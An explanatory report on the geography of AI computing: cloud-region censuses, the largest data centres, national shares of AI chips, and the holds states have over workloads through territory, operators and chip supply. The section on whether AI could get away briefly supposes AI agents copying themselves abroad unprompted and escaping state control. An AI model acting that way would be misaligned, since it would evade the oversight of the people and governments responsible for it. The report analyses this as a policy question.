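# Where AI computing is located, and whether AI systems could move beyond the reach of states

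## What does it take to run an AI model, and what does it mean to move one to another country?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The file can be sent over the internet like any other, but the computers that can run it are harder to obtain. Advanced models need specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a small city, and most of those chips are in a few countries. Governments therefore treat the location of computing as a matter of policy. They restrict the sale of AI chips to rivals, promote data centres at home and argue over who may use those abroad. A longer-term question is whether a large number of AI systems spread over many countries could escape state control or would stay under a handful of governments.

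Running an AI model can involve several countries at once. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. Suppose one of these customers uses chips in Malaysia to run an American developer's model. The model and the chip design would be American, the data centre would be in Malaysia, the company renting out the chips would be from Singapore, and the customer would be Chinese.

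### Chips, clusters and cloud regions

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for this arithmetic that performs thousands of multiplications at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. They differ in speed, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 product) that would have the same throughput.

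A server is one computer, often with eight accelerators, and a big model can need more than one server. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 13 of them, which means two servers. The text that users send also takes up memory. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company with millions of users runs many instances at once. A cluster is a set of accelerators at one site, connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one task.

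A data centre is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* describes them as "warehouses packed with specialized chips" and finds that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Their size is usually measured in IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computers themselves, without cooling and other overhead. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity.

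Most users of this machinery rent it. The largest providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and they sell computing by cloud region. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, defines a region in *Regions and Availability Zones* as a physical location where it clusters data centres. Each of its 39 regions has at least three "availability zones", which have their own power and cooling and lie within 100 kilometres of one another. Its Malaysian region has three. Other providers use the word more loosely, sometimes for a single data centre, so a count of regions is a poor guide to the number of buildings. It is even less useful for estimating the number of accelerators, because many regions have none. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarised a census by Oxford researchers that found accelerators in 132 of 225 regions.

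How useful a site is for AI also depends on whether it is needed for training or inference. Training produces the model's weights. Computers run the model on enormous amounts of data, measure how far each output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. The chips must exchange results throughout, so developers have mostly trained large models in one cluster, or in a few connected by very fast links. Inference is running the finished model. Each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and the copies don't need to communicate, so a developer can spread inference across many modest sites.

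Fine-tuning a model, which means adjusting its weights for a particular purpose, takes far fewer chips than training a new one. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, discusses INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips remotely through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a leading model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

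### The two pieces of an agent

An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. The software runs in a loop, starting by sending the model the instructions and a record of everything so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. If the model requests an action, the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again.

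An agent thus has a small piece and a large one. The small piece is the loop, the instructions, the record and whatever files the agent has accumulated. It will usually fit on an ordinary server or a laptop. A million words of plain text take up about six megabytes, while the trillion-weight model above is more than 100,000 times as large and needs its 13 accelerators. (An agent's files may of course be much bulkier than its record.)

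Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, split its agent system into separate parts. At first, each agent's record, its working files and the loop that calls the model were all in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then separated three components: a log of everything that has happened, the loop, and a "sandbox" in which the agent's code runs. If the loop crashes now, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the loop can start another. The engineers write that they "make no assumptions about the number or location" of these parts, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the log is enough to reconstruct a whole run at any point.

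In this design, an agent's identity from one day to the next depends mostly on a text file, its log. Someone who copied the log to a server in another country could continue running the agent there, but would still need the passwords and access tokens for outside services, which Anthropic keeps in a vault separate from the log and the agent's other files.

An agent's files and the model that processes them need not start out in the same country. According to an Amazon guide republished by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, a customer in AWS's Malaysian region can call Claude through a service in which Amazon's software routes requests to more than 20 regions around the world. The agent's files may therefore be stored near Kuala Lumpur while the model runs on another continent. Customers with legal or security concerns can restrict where their requests are processed. *Beyond Training* (2026),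 a taxonomy of ways to govern AI while it runs, lists region-by-region controls at Amazon and Google, and an Anthropic setting that can be either "us" or "global".

The small piece can be moved, but it does nothing without a model to call. An agent in Malaysia that relies on an American company's model stops working when the company refuses its requests, and doesn't work again until someone connects it to another model.

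### Three things people call "moving a workload"

A workload is any job that someone runs on computers, and people speak of moving one abroad when they mean quite different operations.

**Sending requests to a model abroad.** Only text and data cross the border when a customer uses a model hosted in another country. The weights stay where they are, so the customer has nothing that would work without the provider. The provider or its government can therefore end access, as happened in June 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models would fall under export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons. Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans. The German broadcaster DW reported that Washington lifted the controls about three weeks later and that Fable 5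 became available worldwide again.

Blocking particular customers works less well than shutting a model down for everyone. OpenAI and Google sell model access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, while Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. Yet Anthropic told the US Congress it believed that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, a determined customer can make heavy use of a model it is barred from using, at least until the developer notices.

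**Copying the weights abroad and running them there** doesn't require the developer's involvement if the model is open-weight. Anyone can download such a model, and the developer loses control of the weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A closed model's weights leave the country only if the developer sends them, for instance to serve customers from a foreign cloud region, or if someone steals them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) states that models can "be ported across jurisdictions trivially". That is a fair description of moving the file, but running it requires enough accelerators at the destination. In the Malaysian example, the Chinese customer is paying for those accelerators. It can download an American open-weight model, load it onto the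 rented chips and operate it from Shanghai. The American developer can't shut the model down, but Megaspeed and the building's electricity supplier can.

**Shipping or building the hardware abroad** is the slow kind of move, because chips have to pass customs and a large site needs land, a grid connection and nearly two years. It is also the kind that gives the destination something lasting. Smaller lots of hardware can still move quietly. Tang reported that Singapore has investigated whether servers shipped through it to Malaysia then went on somewhere else.

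Renting has made the third operation unnecessary for many purposes. Tan judges rented computing more than sufficient for training leading models and for intelligence analysis, but notes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons, may need the chips physically at hand. US export rules long focused on shipment and barely restricted rental. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. But the same rule removed an export category for model weights that the US government had created in January 2025 and then declined to enforce, according to the law firm memo Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

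### Three holds a state can have

A government that wants to inspect, restrict or stop a workload needs some control over it. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break this control down into how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the accelerator vendors.

Territory is the most direct basis for a state's authority. Malaysia can send inspectors to a building in Malaysia or cut off its power. International law recognises a state's authority over conduct within its borders, and Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that governments commonly invoke this principle for data centres.

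The second way a state can control an AI system is through its operator. International law lets a state regulate what its own nationals, including companies, do abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data or assist intelligence work, even when the machines are in a third country. The developer of a closed model is also an operator when it runs the service itself, which is why a letter to Anthropic could affect users everywhere.

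Chip supply works differently, because an export licence is a decision about a sale. The supplier's government has the most control before the chips arrive and less afterwards, though a buyer who wants replacements or a larger cluster must buy again. The licence requirement can also depend on who the buyer is, wherever the chips are delivered. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May ties it to the country of the buyer's headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Richardson and colleagues rank chip export controls as the United States' most far-reaching means of control over AI abroad, ahead of American operators. In their survey of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed ones. The survey relied on public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 and had thin coverage of China,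 so it provides little evidence about sites that run on Huawei's chips.

The holds may belong to several states or all to one:

| Arrangement | Territory | Operator | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore company renting out American chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore | United States |
| AWS region in Malaysia with American chips | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| Chinese cloud company in Malaysia with American chips | Malaysia | China | United States |
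| Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips | China | China | China |

A hold is a basis for a claim. Richardson and colleagues distinguish this from control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. The Megaspeed affair is a fair test of how much control holds provide. By Tang's account, the United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all opened inquiries, one for each hold in the table's first row. But the US inquiry began in 2024, and in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary was still complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

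### Why anyone asks whether AI could get away

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) notes that large corporations move easily across borders, while the agencies that enforce the law are small, short of resources and "siloed by geographical jurisdictions". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, cites a warning by Konstantinos Komaitis that burdensome British rules would lead hosting providers to move their servers to more lenient countries. It also mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who could not get American-hosted sites to take down their citizens' content. Legislators have tried to counter such moves by writing the AI Act to cover providers outside the Union if they intend the output for use inside it. This makes the server's location matter less legally, but the Act is harder to enforce against a company with no European office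 or assets.

Some writers extend this argument from companies to AI systems themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points to agents that operate on blockchains, which are ledgers maintained jointly by many computers in different places, and suggests that such technology could shield them from governments and grow into "rival sources of autonomous power". The comparison with multinationals is partly helpful. A company has staff, bank accounts and a registered office, and a state can act against it through any of these. An AI instance needs none of them and can be copied far faster than a subsidiary can be set up. But unlike a company, it needs accelerators for every second it runs. A blockchain can store the small part of an agent on thousands of machines, but the large model that the agent calls still runs on particular chips in a particular building.

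It also matters who moves the AI instances. A firm might move them for tax or regulatory reasons, and a government might do so to get around another government's export rules. More speculatively, AI agents might copy themselves abroad without being told to. Escaping one state also does not mean escaping all of them. The Chinese customer that runs an open-weight model in Malaysia is beyond the reach of an order to the American developer, but its work is now within reach of Malaysia and Singapore. For any large population of instances, we would therefore want to know which governments could stop each one, how many of those governments would have to act together to stop them all, and whether the instances could run anywhere that no government could or would stop them.

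## In which countries are the cloud regions, and what can each of them run?

A government can most easily stop an AI system that runs on its own territory, so it matters how much computing each country hosts. No full public inventory exists. Companies disclose little about the clusters they build for themselves, but cloud providers have to tell customers where they can rent chips and which kinds. Researchers have built maps from those listings.

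### A census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of this sort in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They covered three US providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). In October 2023 they used each company's website and customer interface to list every region and record whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips there. The chips were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100, then the most powerful, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to get around US export limits. They left out Google's TPUs and other custom chips for practical reasons.

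The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost half. The H100 was available in eight American regions and one Dutch region. No provider offered it in China, and none offered the A800 or H800 anywhere.

The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. They treated the A100 and H100 as relevant to training, and the V100 as too slow for training large models but adequate for inference.

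| Group | Best chip on offer | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute North" (17) | A100 or H100 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| "Compute South" (13) | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
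| "Compute Desert" (all others) | None | Nine countries whose regions had none of the chips (Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates), and every country without a region |

The names are only loosely geographical. The "South" includes Switzerland, and also Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A V100 is slower than an H100 and cannot run everything that an H100 can. It has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a trillion-weight model would need at least 32 V100s, compared with 13 H100s.

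Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hosting matters because territorial authority is the easiest kind to enforce, and even the smallest state has it. A regulator could require an audit of a developer's model and data before training starts in a local data centre. A country with only older chips has less influence over training but could still decide which systems run in its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think territorial authority could help states that have no major AI developers to regulate and no large market to exclude developers from.

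That may be too hopeful. A developer that dislikes one country's audit can train in another. The ten people interviewed for the paper, from policy, research and the cloud companies, said customers could usually send training jobs to American regions without a significant loss of performance. A single host therefore has little leverage unless other hosts impose similar rules or chips are so scarce that developers have little choice of where to train. Control over deployment is similarly limited, because residents can send requests to a model that runs abroad.

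### The OECD's method and the newest figures

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has since turned the census into a regular measurement. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which counts the cloud regions of nine providers. These providers account for over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. A pilot with the 2023 data found training-relevant chips in 13 member countries, only inference chips in another four, and neither in the other 21.

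The OECD now collects the data automatically, by querying the software interfaces that providers offer to customers. It records chips for each availability zone and puts them in four tiers:

- Tier 1 chips can train, fine-tune and run models.
- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run them.
- Tier 3 chips can only run them.
- Tier 4 chips are no use for AI.

The V100 is in Tier 2, so by this standard the "Compute South" countries of 2023 could adapt models as well as run them. Tier 1 is broad enough to include both the A100 and Nvidia's far faster B300.

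The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and reports the share of a country's zones in each tier. This share can mislead, because a country with one zone and a few A100s would have 100% of its zones in the A100's tier. The automated version also covers only seven providers so far: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European company Exoscale. Huawei and Oracle are to follow. The classification also omits Huawei's Ascend chips, so for now a Huawei region with thousands of them would not appear.

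The newest country totals come from *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the 2025 study by the same Oxford team that found accelerators in 132 of 225 regions. The study added three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the original six. According to ITPro, 33 countries had accelerator regions, 24 with chips suited to training and nine with inference chips only. The European Union had 27 accelerator regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

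The EU's total was 11 in the first census, 16 fewer than in the later one. European companies ran only six accelerator regions in all, so at least ten of the extra regions must belong to American or Chinese companies. Those companies had either opened new regions, put accelerators into existing ones, or offered chips that the first census didn't record. Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100 regions in 2023, but in the later count Brazil was the only South American country with any accelerators. I doubt that data centres closed in all three countries. It seems more likely that providers changed what they offered, or that the later census counted different chips.

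Ownership is much more concentrated than location. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 accelerator regions and Chinese companies 39. Only 26 regions were in the United States and 22 in mainland China, so American companies had at least 61 abroad and Chinese companies had at least 17 outside the mainland. American or Chinese companies therefore operated 126 of the 132 regions, although 84 were outside both the United States and mainland China. In a survey by Richardson and colleagues, US companies operated 48% of the data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment.

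### Where the providers are now

The companies' own pages are more recent than either census, though they count regions with and without accelerators.

| Provider | Regions | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 39 | 124 availability zones |
| Microsoft | More than 80, including announced ones | More than 500 data centres in 34 countries |
| Google | 43 | 130 zones |
| Oracle | More than 50 | 28 countries |

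Nine of the AWS regions are in North America, and the company plans two more regions, in Saudi Arabia and Chile. AWS had 36 regions in March 2025, according to Rao's *Detailed geographic information for all Amazon Web Services Regions and Availability Zones*, so it has been adding about two a year. Microsoft has grown faster, but mostly in countries where it already had regions. Its older post, *Achieve agility and scale in a dynamic cloud world*, listed more than 60 regions in 35 countries, one country more than Microsoft lists today. Google Cloud published its total in April 2026, and Oracle's *Public Cloud Regions* lists only regions open to the general public.

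Providers use the word "region" loosely, so these totals can't simply be added up or compared. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* describes a region as normally having three or more zones in at least three data centres, but Google's regions in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal have three zones in one or two buildings. Google also leases some of its data centres from other companies.

In the 2023 data, the United States, China and the EU had 97 of the 187 cloud regions. Africa had three, all in South Africa, and South America had nine, five of them in Brazil. There were none in Central Asia or in any low-income country. In the 2025 study, South Africa was still the only African country with accelerator regions.

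### Why providers open a region, and why they don't fill them all with the best chips

A data centre's location matters partly because of distance. A signal takes roughly five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a request from Nairobi to a data centre in Virginia and back takes at least 120 milliseconds. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write a page will hardly notice this delay, but the World Bank's *Compute* (2025) gives live speech recognition and robot control as examples of uses that work better when the data centre is close. Sending large amounts of data over long distances also costs money.

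Law is another reason for cloud companies to put computing in particular countries. Oracle advertises its regions as a way to comply with regional data rules, and Rao writes that Amazon began publishing more detailed locations because customers, especially in heavily regulated industries, wanted to know where their systems were. One of the Oxford team's interviewees expected cloud companies to put training chips in Europe for customers whose data can't leave it. The census gives some support for this, since France, Japan and the United Kingdom each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s, while most countries outside the United States had fewer with A100s.

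Providers also need enough paying customers nearby, reliable electricity and good network connections. Governments can use tax exemptions to attract providers, but the World Bank warns that these may reduce tax revenue and affect electricity prices.

All of this favours having regions in many countries, but large-scale training doesn't, because few cloud customers do it and the chips work best together in one place. An interviewee told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that providers therefore want "a few super units" instead of the same capacity everywhere. The first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, so providers put their best chips there, and developers elsewhere sent their training jobs to those US regions. Export controls explain the lack of H100s in China, but not in Brazil or Switzerland.

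The paper also considers a more temporary cause, that new chips reach American data centres first and spread later. The increase from 17 countries with training-relevant chips to 24 suggests some spread, but it doesn't show that other countries are catching up. A chip that was good enough for training in 2023 may still have qualified in the later count, and by then American sites were installing Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

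### How little a region count says about capacity

The census counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with hundreds of thousands. The Oxford researchers asked their interviewees how many chips the regions held, but nobody could or would tell them, since cloud companies treat the numbers as highly confidential. The interviewees did say that some regions had so few chips that only a limited number of customers could use them. They also generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more of any given chip than a foreign region offering the same one, in which case the census understates the American lead.

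The OECD's method has the same weakness. A single server with eight A100s would put a zone in the top tier, though that server couldn't hold one copy of the trillion-weight model.

Some of the largest sites aren't cloud regions. Finland is in the "Compute Desert", yet Kajaani has LUMI, a supercomputer that belongs to a group of European governments and contains 11,912 GPUs made by AMD, an American rival of Nvidia. In early 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was investing in 340,000 Nvidia chips. A census of public clouds would not include them, because Meta builds clusters for its own use. Such a census can also miss a cloud company's sites. Microsoft already runs some of its most advanced AI supercomputers around Atlanta, but won't open the site as a general cloud region until early 2027.

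A country may have chips that the census didn't find. TIME pointed out that the absence of H100s from China's public regions didn't mean that China had none. One of the interviewees thought that any smuggled chips would be in private clusters, because a public provider that openly offered them would risk its supply from Nvidia. Russia and Iran had no accelerator regions belonging to the six companies, but the census didn't look at domestic providers. The World Bank names Iran among the middle-income countries with a decent number of data centres. These countries are among the most important to the question of whether AI systems could move beyond the reach of the leading states, and a count of the big companies' regions provides almost no information about them.

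Electrical capacity is a better measure of size. The World Bank has figures for co-location data centres, whose owners rent space to other companies' servers:

| Country group | Share of co-location capacity, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| High-income | 77% |
| Upper-middle-income | 18% |
| Lower-middle-income | 5% |
| Low-income | Less than 0.1% |

The United States had nearly 40%, and China 7%. In the first census, by contrast, China had more accelerator regions than the United States. The World Bank's figures are also biased, because they include ordinary servers and leave out the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves. Many of the biggest AI clusters are in those omitted data centres, so AI computing is probably even more concentrated than the table shows.

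Countries without data centres can rent from abroad, but the poorest hardly do. High-income countries bought about 84% of US cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries a share that rounds to zero. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud exports between 2016 and 2021, while China's share rose from 1% to 6%. These trade statistics cover only a small part of the business. Recorded US exports of $8.3 billion in 2023 equalled only 4% of the revenue of the three big American providers, perhaps because sales by a local subsidiary from a local data centre don't count as exports.

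## Where are the largest AI clusters, and how concentrated is computing by country?

Most public estimates of each country's AI computing come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate databases of large data centres, clusters, chip sales, chip owners and chip imports. Estimates based on these databases range from 70 to 80% of the world's AI computing for the United States and from 5 to 15% for China.

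### The largest sites

Epoch AI counts a group of AI buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings may not be networked together, so a site can contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI uses models to estimate power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits, news reports and company disclosures. The table gives the largest sites as of November 2026.

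| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google | Less than 473 | 637,000 |
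| Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | Not given | Not given | 473 | About 490,000 |

The computing figure for Nusajaya is Epoch AI's June projection for October 2026. New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, and New Carlisle gets about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

Nusajaya is the only site outside the United States among the five largest by power. It belongs to a group of data centres, including one at Kempas, that the company DayOne runs in the Malaysian state of Johor. Nusajaya grew eightfold, from about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. Epoch AI's table doesn't list the owner of the chips or the customers who use them, so the public can't tell which governments have power over the site's operator.

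Other foreign sites are much smaller. In the June data, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, Oracle's on the Indonesian island of Batam had 84,000, and one at Sines in Portugal had 32,000. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has roughly 78,000, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Texas has the most American sites (14), followed by Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and many new ones are near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and South.

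The November database has 96 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses the same data, shows 76 of them as operating and 20 as under construction. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of global AI computing. Two months earlier, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) had reported just over 60 sites and a share of 27%. Epoch AI had expanded the project and was adding sites that already existed, so construction can't account for most of the increase.

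More than half of the world's AI computing was therefore in places that the database didn't include. Some of these are probably ordinary data centres too small to qualify, but others may be large sites that nobody has identified. The search depends on news, permits and company statements, which are easier to get in Texas than in Inner Mongolia. Liang reported only three Chinese sites in the top 60, which may be due as much to gaps in the search as to a real shortage of large sites in China.

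The estimates for known sites can change too. In June, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the world's largest site as of late May, at 760,000 H100-equivalents. By November, Prometheus was no longer in the top five, the smallest of which had 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed that many chips, so Epoch AI probably lowered its estimate or divided the site differently.

### Four ways to measure a country's share

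A country's share of computing depends on what the researcher counts: clusters, chip shipments, chip owners or announced plans.

| What is counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips traced through customs, by destination | Since 2022, reported October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |
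| Planned clusters, by location | Up to 2030 and beyond | No reliable share | No reliable share |

Epoch AI has a database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, separate from its database of large data centres. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in the database, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports that Epoch AI estimates the database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance.

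Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The estimate relies on trade records. Nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designed them, go to Taiwan for packaging, which makes a bare chip ready to mount in a computer. Researchers can therefore trace the chips from Taiwan to the countries that import them, without having to find any data centres. They then add an estimate of China's domestic production, which never crosses a border.

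Chip ownership can be estimated by assigning chip sales to buyers. Epoch AI estimates those sales from companies' financial reports and analysts' figures. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that coming from its own TPUs. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

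**Planned capacity** is the least reliable basis for estimating a country's share of computing. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart planned clusters to 2030, but left out China because it had too little information about projects there. It also counted smaller projects with no announced date in its 2030 total. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a Saudi project that may open in 2031, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea and a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI's researchers consider unlikely. Developers can cancel or shrink such projects, and those that open may take years to fill.

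### Why the figures differ

Smuggling explains part of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total, the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million, and Chinese companies owned slightly more than 1 million. That ownership figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for these is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Adding them brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8 to 9% of the total, which stays at 20 million because the sales data already count those chips under other buyers. If customs records include most smuggled chips, smuggling explains more than half of the gap. But Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain, and its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would put China's share between about 7% and 13%.

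Domestic production explains little of the difference between the customs and ownership figures, because both include Huawei's chips. A count of imports alone would badly understate China's total, since Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Errors in estimating Huawei's output would also have little effect on China's share of global capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Even if the true amount were twice the estimate, China's share of the year's new capacity would rise by less than four percentage points.

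The 15% from the cluster database is harder to reconcile with the others. The Federal Reserve describes the Chinese data as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%, because the database also misses most American capacity. The figure is also old. More than half of the AI computing capacity in use today has been sold since May 2025, and most of it went to the United States.

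China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing capacity. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing capacity. The shares differ because Chinese buyers have had to rely on slower chips. In Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B counts as 0.35. These conversions to H100-equivalents use each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's usefulness depends on the work. For example, running a large model takes a lot of memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

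For the United States, the customs figure of 72% and the ownership figure of 71% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. The five companies own many chips in other countries, and some chips in the United States belong to other companies, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave. American companies as a whole therefore own more than 71%.

Chip supply, the third way a state can gain some control over a workload, is even more concentrated than location or ownership. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Of the five chip suppliers in Epoch AI's ownership data, only Huawei is not American.

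None of these measures shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use for training and inference. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor from a Singapore company, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia and a count by ownership to Singapore, so neither includes them in China's share. Epoch AI also leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate, because US rules have generally permitted them. China's share of use is therefore higher than its share of ownership, but there is no comparable public figure for how much higher.

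### Does the United Arab Emirates have 20 million H100-equivalents?

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the whole world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents. If about three-quarters of that was in the United States, all other countries together had less than 4 million. Some published rankings put the United Arab Emirates second, behind the United States and ahead of China, with more than 20 million H100-equivalents, but that figure can't be a count of working chips.

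The number almost certainly comes from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes planned ones. The list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, with an estimated capacity of 20 million H100-equivalents, and Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project for OpenAI, with 2.5 million. Adding up all the Emirati entries, including planned sites, gives more than 22 million. This total counts some capacity twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus.

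The 20 million figure is a rough guess, even for a forecast. Epoch AI derived it from the announced power capacity and the expected completion year, because nobody has announced which chips the campus will use. It equals 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than three times the figure for Colossus 2, so it depends on chips becoming much more efficient by 2030.

Epoch AI's dated estimates for individual sites are a better guide to current capacity. Stargate UAE had no computing capacity in November 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that it would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December and 2 million by January 2028. The December figure is about one-eightieth of the number in the rankings, but it would still make Stargate UAE one of the larger sites outside the United States, though smaller than Nusajaya.

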